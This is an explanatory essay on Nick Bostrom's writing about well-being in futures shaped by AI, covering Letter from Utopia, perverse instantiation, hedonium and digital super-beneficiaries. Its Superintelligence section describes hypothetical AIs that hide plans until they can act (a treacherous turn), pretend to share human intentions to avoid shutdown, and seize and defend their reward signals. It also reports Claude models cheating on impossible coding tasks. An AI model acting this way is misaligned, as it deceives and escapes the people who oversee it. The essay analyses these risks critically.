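# Nick Bostrom on well-being in futures shaped by AI

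## How good does Bostrom think life could become?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who works on artificial intelligence and the long-run future of humanity. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Many readers know him for his warnings about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. For about twenty years he has also written about how good life might be if things go well.

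Most of Bostrom's thinking about well-being in futures shaped by AI is in four works. *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a short fictional letter. *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book about the dangers of an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, and some of its examples involve machines told to make people happy. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), written with Carl Shulman, is about minds that run on computer hardware and whose interests may matter in their own right. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where they have overcome their practical problems.

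### Three theories of well-being

In philosophy, well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Most philosophers defend a version of one of three theories about what it consists in. Hedonists hold that it consists only in pleasure and the absence of suffering. Preference theorists hold that it consists in getting what we want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them.

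In ordinary life the three are hard to tell apart, because people mostly want friends, enjoy having them and learn things from them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick devised a case that separates them, called the experience machine. Scientists could float you in a tank and feed your brain any experiences you liked. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

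A hedonist must say that life in the machine goes better than life outside it, provided that it is more pleasant. For a preference theorist, it depends on what you want. If you want to write a novel, the machine doesn't satisfy that desire, even if you never find out that there is no novel. It does if all you ever wanted was the feeling of writing one. An objective list theorist will say that you have lost something even then, since you have no friends, have achieved nothing and are badly wrong about your own situation.

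Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Hedonists can answer that people refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine instead that they were already in the machine, and many preferred to stay. So the case is more useful for showing where the theories disagree than for deciding which is true.

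### The letter and its three transformations

The letter's narrator is one of the reader's possible futures, and asks for the reader's help in coming into existence. The narrator also speaks for the possible futures of the reader's contemporaries, for children not yet born, and for artificial persons someone may one day create.

Bostrom starts from the reader's own best moment, which might have been a discovery, a triumph with true friends, a melody, or a prayer that felt heard. For an hour the reader may have wondered why life can't always be like this. Then the feeling faded into routine, since humans are "not built for lasting bliss". The narrator says people will need technology that physically changes them in three ways to reach Utopia, and that meditation, wishful thinking or an act of parliament won't get them there.

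They must first secure life by curing the causes of early death, then ageing itself, and in time moving the mind to something more durable than biological tissue. The narrator counts any death before the heat death of the universe as premature, provided the life is good. In this view, the value of extra years depends entirely on how good life is during them.

The second task is to expand cognition. The narrator lists special faculties that humans already have, including music, mathematics, spirituality, humour, eroticism and gossip, and says people should enlarge these and look for others. Intelligence is partly a means, because without insight people would lose their way. The narrator also calls mind an end, "for it is in the spacetime of awareness that Utopia will exist".

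The narrator turns last to elevating well-being, and talks about pleasure, a few grains of which are said to be worth more than a king's treasure. In Utopia it "pervades all we do, everything we experience", and people sprinkle it in their tea. The narrator considers removing misery urgent, but adds an "upside imperative" to bring about enjoyments that no human has yet felt.

The good life in the letter involves more than pleasure, although a quick reading could suggest hedonism. Pleasure that pervades everything people do requires other things in their lives, and the letter describes many, including understanding, beauty, play, love, adventure and a society that its members keep shaping. Each of the narrator's good feelings also has its own meaning and evokes a whole world.

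A committed hedonist could still accept nearly all of it. New senses would open new sources of pleasure, a larger mind would enjoy them more finely, and a longer life would leave time for them. Even the line about mind as an end comes with a reason that suits hedonists, since pleasure exists in awareness too. One passage fits less well. Imperfection remains in Utopia, the narrator says, as a way of honouring the wishes of the past and the commitments people made along the way. A society that cared for nothing but pleasure would have no reason to put up with that. (It might, though, be a moral debt to the dead that adds nothing to anyone's well-being.)

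The most natural reading is that several things make life in Utopia good and that its people enjoy all of them. We can't rely too heavily on this reading, because Bostrom wrote the letter to arouse a desire, and the narrator never faces Nozick's question. The narrator doesn't say whether the friends and adventures of Utopia are real, or whether it would matter if they weren't.

### Goods that humans cannot yet grasp

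According to the narrator, even the reader's best moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. Bostrom attributes this gap to humans' limited capacities, using music as an example. A world without music would be much poorer, but a creature with no ear for music would not notice the loss. Humans may likewise fail to notice that other goods are missing.

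In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) makes the same case in plain prose. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and they call beings with vastly greater capacities than ours "posthuman". Bostrom thinks the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are presumably a tiny part of what physics allows. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and he sees no reason to think that humans are free of similar limits. Some of the ways of living beyond those limits may be extremely valuable, which he considers a reason to develop the means to explore them and find out.

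Bostrom compares the limit he has in mind to our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional hypersphere, which a mathematician can still define and prove things about. Likewise, human sentences might be able to express every idea that posthumans have.

This is much more cautious than the letter. The space of possible lives must also contain dreadful ones, and its size is no evidence of how good the best ones are. Bostrom partly concedes this in his example of Beethoven and Goethe. With centuries of health, they might have reached a maturity "that we can barely imagine", or they might have become rigid old grumps who talked only about the achievements of their youth. The example supports exploring but doesn't justify the narrator's certainty about what the explorers will find.

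It is also puzzling how something can be good for a person who can neither understand nor want it. Bostrom borrows an answer from the philosopher David Lewis, who defines your values as exactly the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly from experience and could think about them with complete clarity. A posthuman good could meet that definition today. It would then already be one of your values, though you have not yet recognised it, and seeking it would not mean giving up what you care about now.

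Lewis's theory is related to the preference theory but uses idealised wants in place of actual ones. Bostrom offers it as an example without committing himself to it. The theory runs into difficulty with posthuman goods, the cases he cares about, because you would have to grow a new capacity to become acquainted with them, and that may change what you want. If a surgeon rewired your brain so that you loved sorting gravel, your new enthusiasm would not be evidence of what you valued before. A defender of the argument has to explain why learning to hear a new kind of music is different. It may be different because the new sense reveals something that was already there to appreciate, but that answer depends on the assumption that some things are worth appreciating regardless of what one wants.

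### Warnings, and an earlier text

Bostrom also warns in the letter that removing painful emotions may damage something useful, because the roots of suffering lie deep in the brain and every emotion has a function. "Fools will build fools' paradises," the narrator says, and advises people to go easy on engineering paradise until they are wise enough to do it properly. This is one reason expanding cognition matters to the third transformation. People who could raise their own pleasure before they understood themselves might settle for wireheading, the direct stimulation of a pleasure signal, and lose the activities that pleasure was supposed to pervade.

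The letter's second warning is political. The reader objects that the search for utopia has historically been "a dangerous folly and an incitement to mischief", and the narrator replies that this is not a bad way to think about it. Utopia in the letter is neither a place nor a form of social organisation. The narrator fears that pursuing it will bring out the worst in people, and tells them to turn away if they sense danger.

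These passages come from version 3.3 (2020). The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom co-founded, put his first version of *Letter from Utopia* (2005) online. Most of the changes since then are stylistic, but a few concern well-being. In the 2005 version, the third transformation is to elevate "your emotional well-being"; Bostrom later dropped "your emotional". The early narrator also suggests that humour, music, mathematics and the other faculties "give life much of its meaning", and names vitality, understanding and pleasure among Utopia's essential aspects. The 2020 version omits both remarks and has a new series of short questions and answers near the end, which includes the line about imperfection and past commitments.

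The early text therefore states more plainly that pleasure is one good among several. Its three essential aspects match the three transformations, and the word "among" allows for others. Nothing suggests that Bostrom cut the sentence because he had stopped believing it, but the later version of the letter is easier to read as hedonist.

### Two objections

Andy Miah, a British scholar of science communication, answered an early version of Bostrom's letter with a letter to posthumanity from "Your Previous Self". In *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, Miah (2007) doubts that uninterrupted bliss would be an improvement. The love between him and his partner has grown because of hardship they went through, and he can't easily separate the bliss from the hardship. He would like to keep the hardship of raising a child, though he writes that nobody should seek a hardship like recurring kidney stones. He also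 asks the narrator, "What is happiness for you?", and notes that the narrator seems reconciled with the world in a way that is richer than happiness.

Bostrom can accept a fair amount of this. His narrator doesn't offer bliss in place of love or adventure, and the warning about emotions and their functions already allows that some unpleasant feelings are necessary. The rest of the objection depends on how hardship contributes to a love like Miah's. It may just have caused two people to trust each other, in which case better technology might produce the same trust with less pain. But perhaps having come through it together is part of what they value. Then no substitute will do, for much the same reason that the experience machine can't supply a real friend. In the letter, suffering survives in Utopia only as a salt trace on the cheeks of those who remember earlier times, which leaves little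 room for this second possibility.

Miah also doubts that any capacity is beyond imagining, since people told the story of Icarus long before anyone could fly. The hypersphere example is a reply to this, because we can imagine that someone has an ability without having any idea what it would be like to use it.

The other objection is about identity. The narrator has read every library and lived through many kinds of human life, and in such a mind one person's seventy years would be a very small part. If that being is not the reader, then the reader has no life in Utopia to look forward to, and the invitation to choose this life "for yourself" is empty. Bostrom takes up the worry in *Transhumanist Values* and replies in three ways:

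- Many enhancements would leave the person in existence. An education transforms someone's mental life and a cure can add decades to it, and nobody thinks that the original person has ended. Adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them does, so long as most of a person's important memories, activities and feelings survive.
- Identity is not everything. People might be satisfied if some parts of themselves lived on and flourished.
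- People may favour a posthuman future because posthumans would lead more worthwhile lives, whoever those posthumans turned out to be.

Only the first reply defends the claim that Utopia would be good for the reader. The other two are reasons to want such lives to exist. The first is most convincing for moderate changes, such as adding some decades of life and some memory. For changes as large as the narrator's, Bostrom relies on their being gradual, and compares them to a baby growing into an adult. The comparison helps, since most people think they were once that baby. But it is less clear that the baby had reason to look forward to an adult's pleasure in philosophy.

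### How soon?

One of the questions Bostrom added to the end of the letter is what guilt is in Utopia. The answer is "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner". If life could be as good as the narrator claims, people lose a lot by waiting for it, and those who die in the meantime miss it altogether.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much superintelligence could lengthen people's lives. He takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence at once or never, and a launch kills everyone with probability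 x, then launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent.

The result is a break-even point under stark assumptions, and Bostrom goes on to relax them. He also lets the quality of life vary, by weighting each year before and after the launch. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the break-even risks:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
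|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A tenfold gain in quality moves the threshold by 60 percentage points if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, but by less than three if it adds more than a thousand. In the long-life case, length, the first of the letter's transformations, accounts for nearly all of the result, and the surpassing joy that fills most of the letter hardly affects it.

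Quality of life matters more once waiting is an option. Suppose that the initial risk is 50 per cent, that safety research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, and that people discount the future at 3 per cent a year. The best delay is then 11.3 years if life afterwards is no better than now, and 6.7 years if it is twice as good. Beyond a certain point, further improvement makes little difference, so a life 10,000 times better does not justify much more hurry than a moderately better one. The model represents quality as a number, so a hedonist, a preference theorist and an objective list theorist could all use it, each with a different figure.

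Bostrom summarizes his findings in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom takes the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In a note above the paper's online version, he stresses that there are "other important factors, not covered here" that would affect the best timing all things considered.

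The largest of these is everyone who does not exist yet. The letter's narrator spoke for unborn children and artificial persons as well as for the reader's own future, and the 2026 models give no weight to either group. Including them could reverse the advice, because they would lose everything through extinction but might lose very little by comparison through a delay. As Bostrom notes, he showed in 2003 that from an impersonal perspective, which counts all possible future generations, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

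## What goes wrong if a powerful AI is told to make people happy?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what might happen if people asked a machine to engineer paradise for them. The chapter *Is the default outcome doom?* describes several short cases in which programmers give an AI a well-meant goal, and it fulfils the goal as stated in a way they never intended. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares it to stories about genies and King Midas. Unlike the AI in Bostrom's cases, though, genies often mean to cheat people.

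The cases assume that the AI has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and always takes the action that best achieves it. They also assume that the AI is so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it. Bostrom argues separately that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't count on a very intelligent machine to be kind.

### From smiles to a loop of bliss

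The first goal is "Make us smile". The AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, which produces far more smiling than the jokes and good news the programmers presumably have in mind. The programmers then add a condition that the AI must not interfere directly with facial muscles. The AI produces the same constant smiles by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

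A smile is only an outward sign of happiness, so Bostrom next considers the goal "Make us happy". In his example, the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains, though he adds that this is a rather inefficient way to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would more plausibly "upload" people, copying their brains in fine detail and running the copies as software. It could give these minds the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy, and replay it for ever on fast computers. This counts as making us happy only if the uploaded minds are still "us".

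Bostrom also considers an AI with a conscience, whose goal is to avoid feeling guilty. The AI achieves this by removing the part of itself that produces guilt.

The patches fail because the programmers have specified something measurable that usually accompanies what they care about. Because humans have limited means, their easiest way to make people smile is to please them. A stronger optimiser can search through many more ways of producing smiles, and some will be easier than being funny. A patch rules out one of these, and the optimiser moves on to another. Adding a second goal needn't help either. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, quotes Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong as saying that an AI told to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

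Even if programmers tell an AI to pursue happiness itself, they must define happiness in terms a computer can apply. Bostrom points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so any definition must be built from mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Their definition may be one more stand-in for happiness. In the electrode and bliss-loop cases, however, Bostrom sets this problem aside and supposes that the AI really does aim at our happiness. If something still goes wrong, happiness itself must have been a stand-in for the good life the programmers had in mind.

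Testing the AI first might not reveal the problem. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it pleases everyone by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead. If it thinks of this before it is strong enough to get away with it, it may hide the idea until it can act. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

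Giving the AI a more modest goal may not solve the problem either. Bostrom discusses an AI that must make at least a million paperclips but can never be certain that it has done so, which gives it a reason to keep making and checking them. An AI told to make everyone fairly happy could keep checking in the same way. Programmers could instead have it accept the first plan it finds with a 95 per cent chance of success, but that plan might be as drastic as the one they were trying to avoid. Bostrom doesn't rule out a solution, but he says it is much easier to convince yourself you have found one than to find one.

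### Two kinds of wireheading

People use the word "wireheading" for two things. One is the direct stimulation of a human's or animal's pleasure centres. Bostrom traces the term to the science-fiction writer Larry Niven in 1973, and the idea to brain stimulation experiments, including one by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* uses the word in this sense when it discusses how to "wirehead people safely".

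In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "wireheading" for an AI seizing its own reward signal. Engineers often train AI by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward for doing well and learns to get more of it. If the AI's final goal is to maximise future reward, it has to please humans as long as they control the signal. Once it can take control of the signal, it can fix it at its maximum, and human approval no longer affects its reward.

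The AI with the electrodes wireheads humans, though Bostrom doesn't use that word for it. Those humans at least feel pleasure. When an AI wireheads itself, no human benefits, and the reward may be just a number that produces no feeling in the AI.

Bostrom argues that an AI of the second kind could be dangerous even after maxing out its reward. Like a heroin addict, it might lose interest in the rest of the world, but it would still need to secure its supply. The AI is trying to maximise the reward it expects over time, so it has reason to make the signal last and to stop anyone interrupting it. It could build backup systems and defences, and if it ran out of ideas, it could build more computers to look for risks it had missed. Each addition might help only a tiny amount, but the AI has no other use for the resources and so no reason to stop. Humans would be at risk because they could interfere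 and because their bodies contain matter the AI could use.

This depends on the AI's design. An AI that cared only about the next few minutes would have much less reason to build for the long term, a point Grace makes about short time horizons in general. Bostrom allows in a note that some reinforcement learners might disable themselves safely on discovering the trick, but he argues that designers could easily be wrong about which kind they had built.

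### Would it not know what we meant?

Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence may well understand that people who ask to be happy aren't asking for a minute of drugged ecstasy repeated over and over. But its goal would still be to make us happy, and it would use its knowledge of what we meant only as a means to that goal. For example, it could pretend to share our intentions until it is too powerful for us to switch off. People similarly look for loopholes in a tax law even when they know exactly what the law is for.

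The reply shows that understanding doesn't guarantee concern, but whether an AI would lack concern depends on how it came to have its goals. In a commentary for IEET, the philosopher John Danaher (2014) mentions Richard Loosemore's criticism that the problem assumes a style of AI which developers need not adopt. Bostrom mostly pictures programmers writing a goal in code, whereas today's language models learn the concept of happiness from human writing. He partly anticipated this, suggesting that an AI with good general language skills could use them to work out what "morally right" means. He also suggests that if we knew how to build in the instruction "Do What I Mean", we could use it as the whole goal. The difficulty would then be getting the AI to act on what it had understood.

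Current models already exploit gaps between a score and the task behind it. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking*, the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of them, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent without that instruction and 37.5 per cent with it. In its own report on the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases involving disabled checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. These results show that an explicit instruction can reduce shortcuts without ending them, which is evidence about the mechanism in Bostrom's cases but not about happiness.

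The philosopher Steve Petersen is more hopeful than Bostrom, and argues from premises that Bostrom mostly accepts. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins by arguing that goals are vague. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper, and happiness is vaguer still. Programmers can't settle every question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its final goal is.

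It is puzzling how anything could learn to revise its own goal. If the AI revises its goal for a reason, that reason looks like its real goal, and if it has no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that we make vague aims more definite by fitting them together with our other aims and beliefs. He thinks that when Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, Scrooge does more than find a better route to an old goal.

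An AI that reasoned like this would want its future versions to share its goals. Because software is easy to copy and change, it would find no sharp line between those versions and its successors, or between itself and its predecessors, including its human designers. The designers' goals would therefore help determine its own. The designers are linked to other people in the same way, and Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is more or less the attempt to reconcile everyone's goals. Such an AI would consider why people wanted to be happy, and would have good reason to reject the bliss loop.

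An AI that consults people's purposes may not come to share them. It could study its designers closely to learn what they meant by "happy" and still give no weight to anything else they wanted. Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering, which suggests that consistency alone does not make an agent ethical. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

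Petersen makes an exception for goals so simple that the AI has nothing to learn. These may include a reward signal or any measure of pleasure simple enough to write directly in code. Programmers who simplified happiness to make it easier to specify could therefore lose the protection he describes.

### Hedonium

Suppose the AI's goal is to maximize the balance of pleasure over pain in the world, no matter who feels it. Bostrom expects it to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would build computers, run digital minds in a state of euphoria, and then look for ways to use less computing power. If a mind can feel pleasure without memory, perception, language or planning, the AI would leave them out and perhaps keep only the reward circuitry. It might also simulate minds in less detail, store the results of common calculations, or have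 many minds share most of their machinery. We would probably all die, because simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

To define pleasure for such an AI, programmers would have to know which physical processes feel good, and philosophers of mind have not settled that. If the definition were slightly wrong, the AI might eliminate something that pleasure requires while its measure of pleasure kept rising. The universe would then fill with processes that are "unconscious and completely worthless". Hedonists should fear this at least as much as anyone else, since they believe pleasure is the only good and none would be left.

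Even if we knew which processes feel good, we would still have to decide how to count the pleasure. Bostrom asks how to weigh intensity against duration, and whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. The bliss loop raises a similar problem. If replaying the same minute adds nothing, an AI trying to produce more pleasure would have to vary the experience.

Bostrom describes another way the world could end up without enjoyment. Competition could lead digital minds to hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules, until no conscious being is left. He calls this "a Disneyland without children", because the economy could be very rich and have nobody to benefit from it.

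### Do the cases count against hedonism?

The cases are good evidence that giving a powerful AI a badly specified goal is dangerous. Most of them don't help us decide which theory of well-being is true. A hedonist has no reason to approve of paralysed smiles or unconscious hedonium, since neither involves any pleasure.

The electrodes and the bliss loop are harder for hedonists, because there the pleasure is real. Hedonists have to say that the people in the loop are doing extremely well, perhaps better than anyone in Nozick's experience machine. Bostrom defines perverse instantiation by what the programmers intended, so calling the loop perverse doesn't settle whether it is good for the people in it. A hedonist programmer could have intended exactly that outcome. The case refutes hedonism only if we judge that the loop is bad for these people despite their pleasure.

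Many readers will judge that it is, but some of what repels us has little to do with well-being. The AI forced the loop on people who never agreed to it. We may also doubt that a mind confined to one drugged minute is still the same person. A fairer test would be someone who freely chooses the loop, survives the change and feels all the pleasure. If that life still seems a poor one, the likely reason is the one an objective list theorist gives against the experience machine, that things like friends and knowledge are good for us apart from the pleasure they bring. A hedonist will ask why they matter to someone who could not be enjoying life more.

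Hedonium also raises a question about how to act. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) argues that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, seem committed to converting all accessible matter into bliss, including humans and other animals. A hedonist about well-being can reject this because they think it wrong to kill people to make room for more pleasure. Bostrom writes that it is unclear how desirable hedonium would be if the pleasure were real, and elsewhere in the book he is inclined to spare our own galaxy from conversion.

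Goals based on the other theories of well-being would be no safer. An AI told to satisfy people's preferences might alter them until everyone wanted whatever was easiest to provide. One told to give people friendship and knowledge would need definitions of both, and could look for the easiest way to meet those definitions. Bostrom chose happiness to make his example concrete, and writes that similar issues would arise with justice, freedom or self-development.

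## Could digital minds gain more from resources than humans, and what would they be owed?

An AI told to maximise pleasure would replace us with hedonium because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. That inefficiency would raise a moral problem even if nobody gave an AI such a goal. In the book that contains the experience machine, Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, so they seem committed to sacrificing everyone to the monster, which Nozick thought unacceptable. The British philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one, but pointed out that a large enough number of lives would lead to much the same result.

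Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people may one day be able to build "utility monsters". They consider "monster" pejorative, so they use two other terms. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so relieving its headache would matter more than relieving a human's, even if both hurt equally. Some philosophers deny that anything could have a higher status than humans, but the argument mostly concerns super-beneficiaries and assumes only that digital minds could matter at least as much as we do.

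### Nine paths

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more well-being from resources than humans do.

| Path | How digital minds could do better | Theory of well-being it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copying a mind takes little time once the hardware exists | Any |
| Cost of living | Computing costs less than food, housing and transport | Any |
| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more experienced time into a year | Any that values a longer experienced life |
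| Hedonic skew | They spend more time in pleasure, without growing bored | Hedonism, or another theory that counts pleasure |
| Hedonic range | They feel pleasures more intense than any human can | Hedonism, or another theory that counts pleasure |
| Inexpensive preferences | They want things that are very easy to provide | Preference theory |
| Preference strength | They want things more strongly than humans can | Preference theory |
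| Objective list goods and flourishing | They have more knowledge, virtue, friendship or achievement | Objective list theory, or the view that well-being is flourishing |
| Mind scale | Minds much smaller or larger than ours use resources better | Any, depending on how well-being grows with size |

Switching theories of well-being doesn't easily avoid the conclusion that digital minds could gain more from resources than humans. Some ways they could gain more count under every theory, and each theory also has at least one of its own. All of these assume that a digital mind can have well-being. If software can't feel anything, a hedonist has no reason to give it resources, however cheap or fast it is.

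The first path doesn't quite fit the list, because large numbers don't make anyone a super-beneficiary. David Mathers makes this point in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the consultancy Arb Research. A million minds that each use resources exactly as well as a human have a million claims, but neither the individual minds nor the group is more efficient than a human. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that numbers still affect what humans would have to give up, and their abstract does separate collective benefits from individual ones. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a later list of views they call tentative, Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal, so even exact copies would add to the total. *Superintelligence*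 had left that question open.

### Stronger pleasures and cheaper wishes

The case that digital minds could have a wider hedonic range than humans comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of ever reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers wouldn't have to keep this imbalance and might build minds whose pleasures are as good as the worst pains are bad.

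Mathers doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's. You can compare two of your own headaches, but there is no obvious scale for comparing yours with a stranger's, and he thinks one of the best solutions is to treat every mind's maximum as equal. A commenter on his post suggests starting with a digital copy of a human brain and changing it in steps, each designed to make its experiences more intense. The commenter also says that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, so no rescaling could make both their greatest pleasures and their worst pains equal. Mathers concedes that this probably rules out the simple version of his idea. Superhuman pleasure therefore remains possible, but there is no agreed way to measure how much greater it would be.

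For a preference theorist, the easiest way to make a super-beneficiary is to build a mind that wants very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants a particular red button pressed at least once. On a functional view of preferences, these minds need not be conscious. Some preference theorists count only reasonable desires, or desires that the person endorses and has feelings about. Designers could probably meet those conditions too, by giving digital minds desires for love and knowledge close to those of humans, and a virtual world that satisfies those desires using few resources. Still, it is hard to believe that a mind is doing wonderfully just because there are at least fourteen stars, and the example may be a better reason to doubt the simplest preference theory than to give such minds resources.

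Superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of. In the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, utility numbers describe an agent's choices, including choices between gambles. Suppose a mind assigns 0 to staying at home, 5 to a walk and 10 to a concert. It will be indifferent between a guaranteed walk and a coin toss between the concert and staying at home. If you multiply all three numbers by 1,000 and add 7, the new numbers describe the same choices. In general, *u* and *au* + *b* describe the same preferences whenever *a* is positive. So a mind whose utilities run into the millions doesn't necessarily want anything more strongly than a human does.

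To compare the strength of different minds' preferences, we need an extra rule that puts them on one scale. Some rules give everyone's preferences equal weight, which mostly excludes super-beneficiaries with stronger-than-human preferences. But a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person, and these rules leave out the emotions by which we normally judge how badly someone wants something. Another option is to weight minds by their bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom think this comes too close to "might makes right", and it gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak. They don't settle on a rule, and as Mathers says, they offer little argument that stronger-than-human preferences are possible. Preference strength is probably their weakest case for super-beneficiaries, though their conclusion can hold without it.

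Digital minds could also be better off than humans according to objective list theories of well-being. A digital mind might sustain more and deeper friendships than we can, pursue enormously complicated projects without losing interest, and never do wrong. Mathers wonders whether a mind that maximised one of these goods would have much of the others. He suggests that boredom is useful to us because it moves us on from one good thing to the next. If the best lives contain a balance of goods, designers of digital minds would have to aim for that balance.

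### What size should a mind be?

Larger minds take more resources to build and presumably have more well-being, but well-being may not grow in proportion to resources. Suppose a mind built with *c* units of resources has well-being *c*^*k*. Then *R* units can build *R*/*c* minds with a total well-being of *R* × *c*^(*k* − 1). The total is greatest with many tiny minds if *k* is less than 1, and with a few giant ones if *k* is more than 1. With 100 units and *k* = 0.5, a hundred minds of 1 unit each have a total well-being of 100, while a single mind of 100 units has 10. With *k* = 2, the single mind has 10,000.

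Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best, because something special would have to happen near our size. Even then, our brains contain much that a designer could leave out. For example, much of the cortex processes detailed vision, and blind people are no less aware than anyone else. In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman hold that significant consciousness requires significant computation, which would limit how small a useful mind could be.

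### One human month

Digital minds could have a strong claim to resources even without superhuman bliss. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this by supposing that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support either 120 months of digital life or one month of human life. If a month is worth as much to a digital mind as to a human, anyone trying to do the most good with scarce energy has a strong reason to choose the digital minds. Mathers notes that their paper contains little evidence on the relative costs, apart from the expected fall in hardware prices.

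Multiplying the 120 by the speed at which digital minds might run would be a mistake, because a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice the hardware. The same resources therefore support roughly the same amount of experienced life. Speed matters because it lets one individual use far more resources. A digital mind might be able to buy a thousand extra years of experienced life within a year, which even a rich human can't do.

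### Should anyone create them?

People who think it important to create good new lives will find super-beneficiaries very attractive. Some would regard a failure to create them as an existential catastrophe, because the future would be so much worse than it could have been. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have reason to oppose creating posthumans, since beings with greater moral status or potential for well-being could acquire a dominant claim to resources that humans need.

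A person-affecting view of ethics, like the one Bostrom adopts in his calculations about timing, supports Agar. Jan Narveson gave the view its best-known slogan, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If we have duties only to people who already exist, we needn't create super-beneficiaries, and we shouldn't if doing so would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. They find it more plausible to give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

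Mathers thinks this objection conflates two claims. You can believe that a child's future happiness is no reason to have the child, and still think it is wrong to leave a ruined climate to whoever is born. The climate example therefore doesn't refute everyone who is neutral about creating happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom might agree, since they present the strict view as only one way to justify refusing. They also discuss asymmetric views, on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives even if we have none to create happy ones. Such views support tight restrictions on digital minds, because a technology that could produce superhuman happiness might also produce superhuman misery.

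### Sharing with minds that exist

Once super-beneficiaries exist, a person-affecting view no longer excludes them. A simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity perish as soon as it stopped being useful. Most people reject that conclusion, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles also lead to problems.

Suppose a basic income fund can keep 1,000 people at subsistence, and 999,000 digital minds with an equal claim then join them. (A thousand minds would reach about that number after ten rounds of copying.) An equal split gives each claimant a thousandth of what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spends the money wherever it buys the most life, nearly all of it goes to the digital minds.

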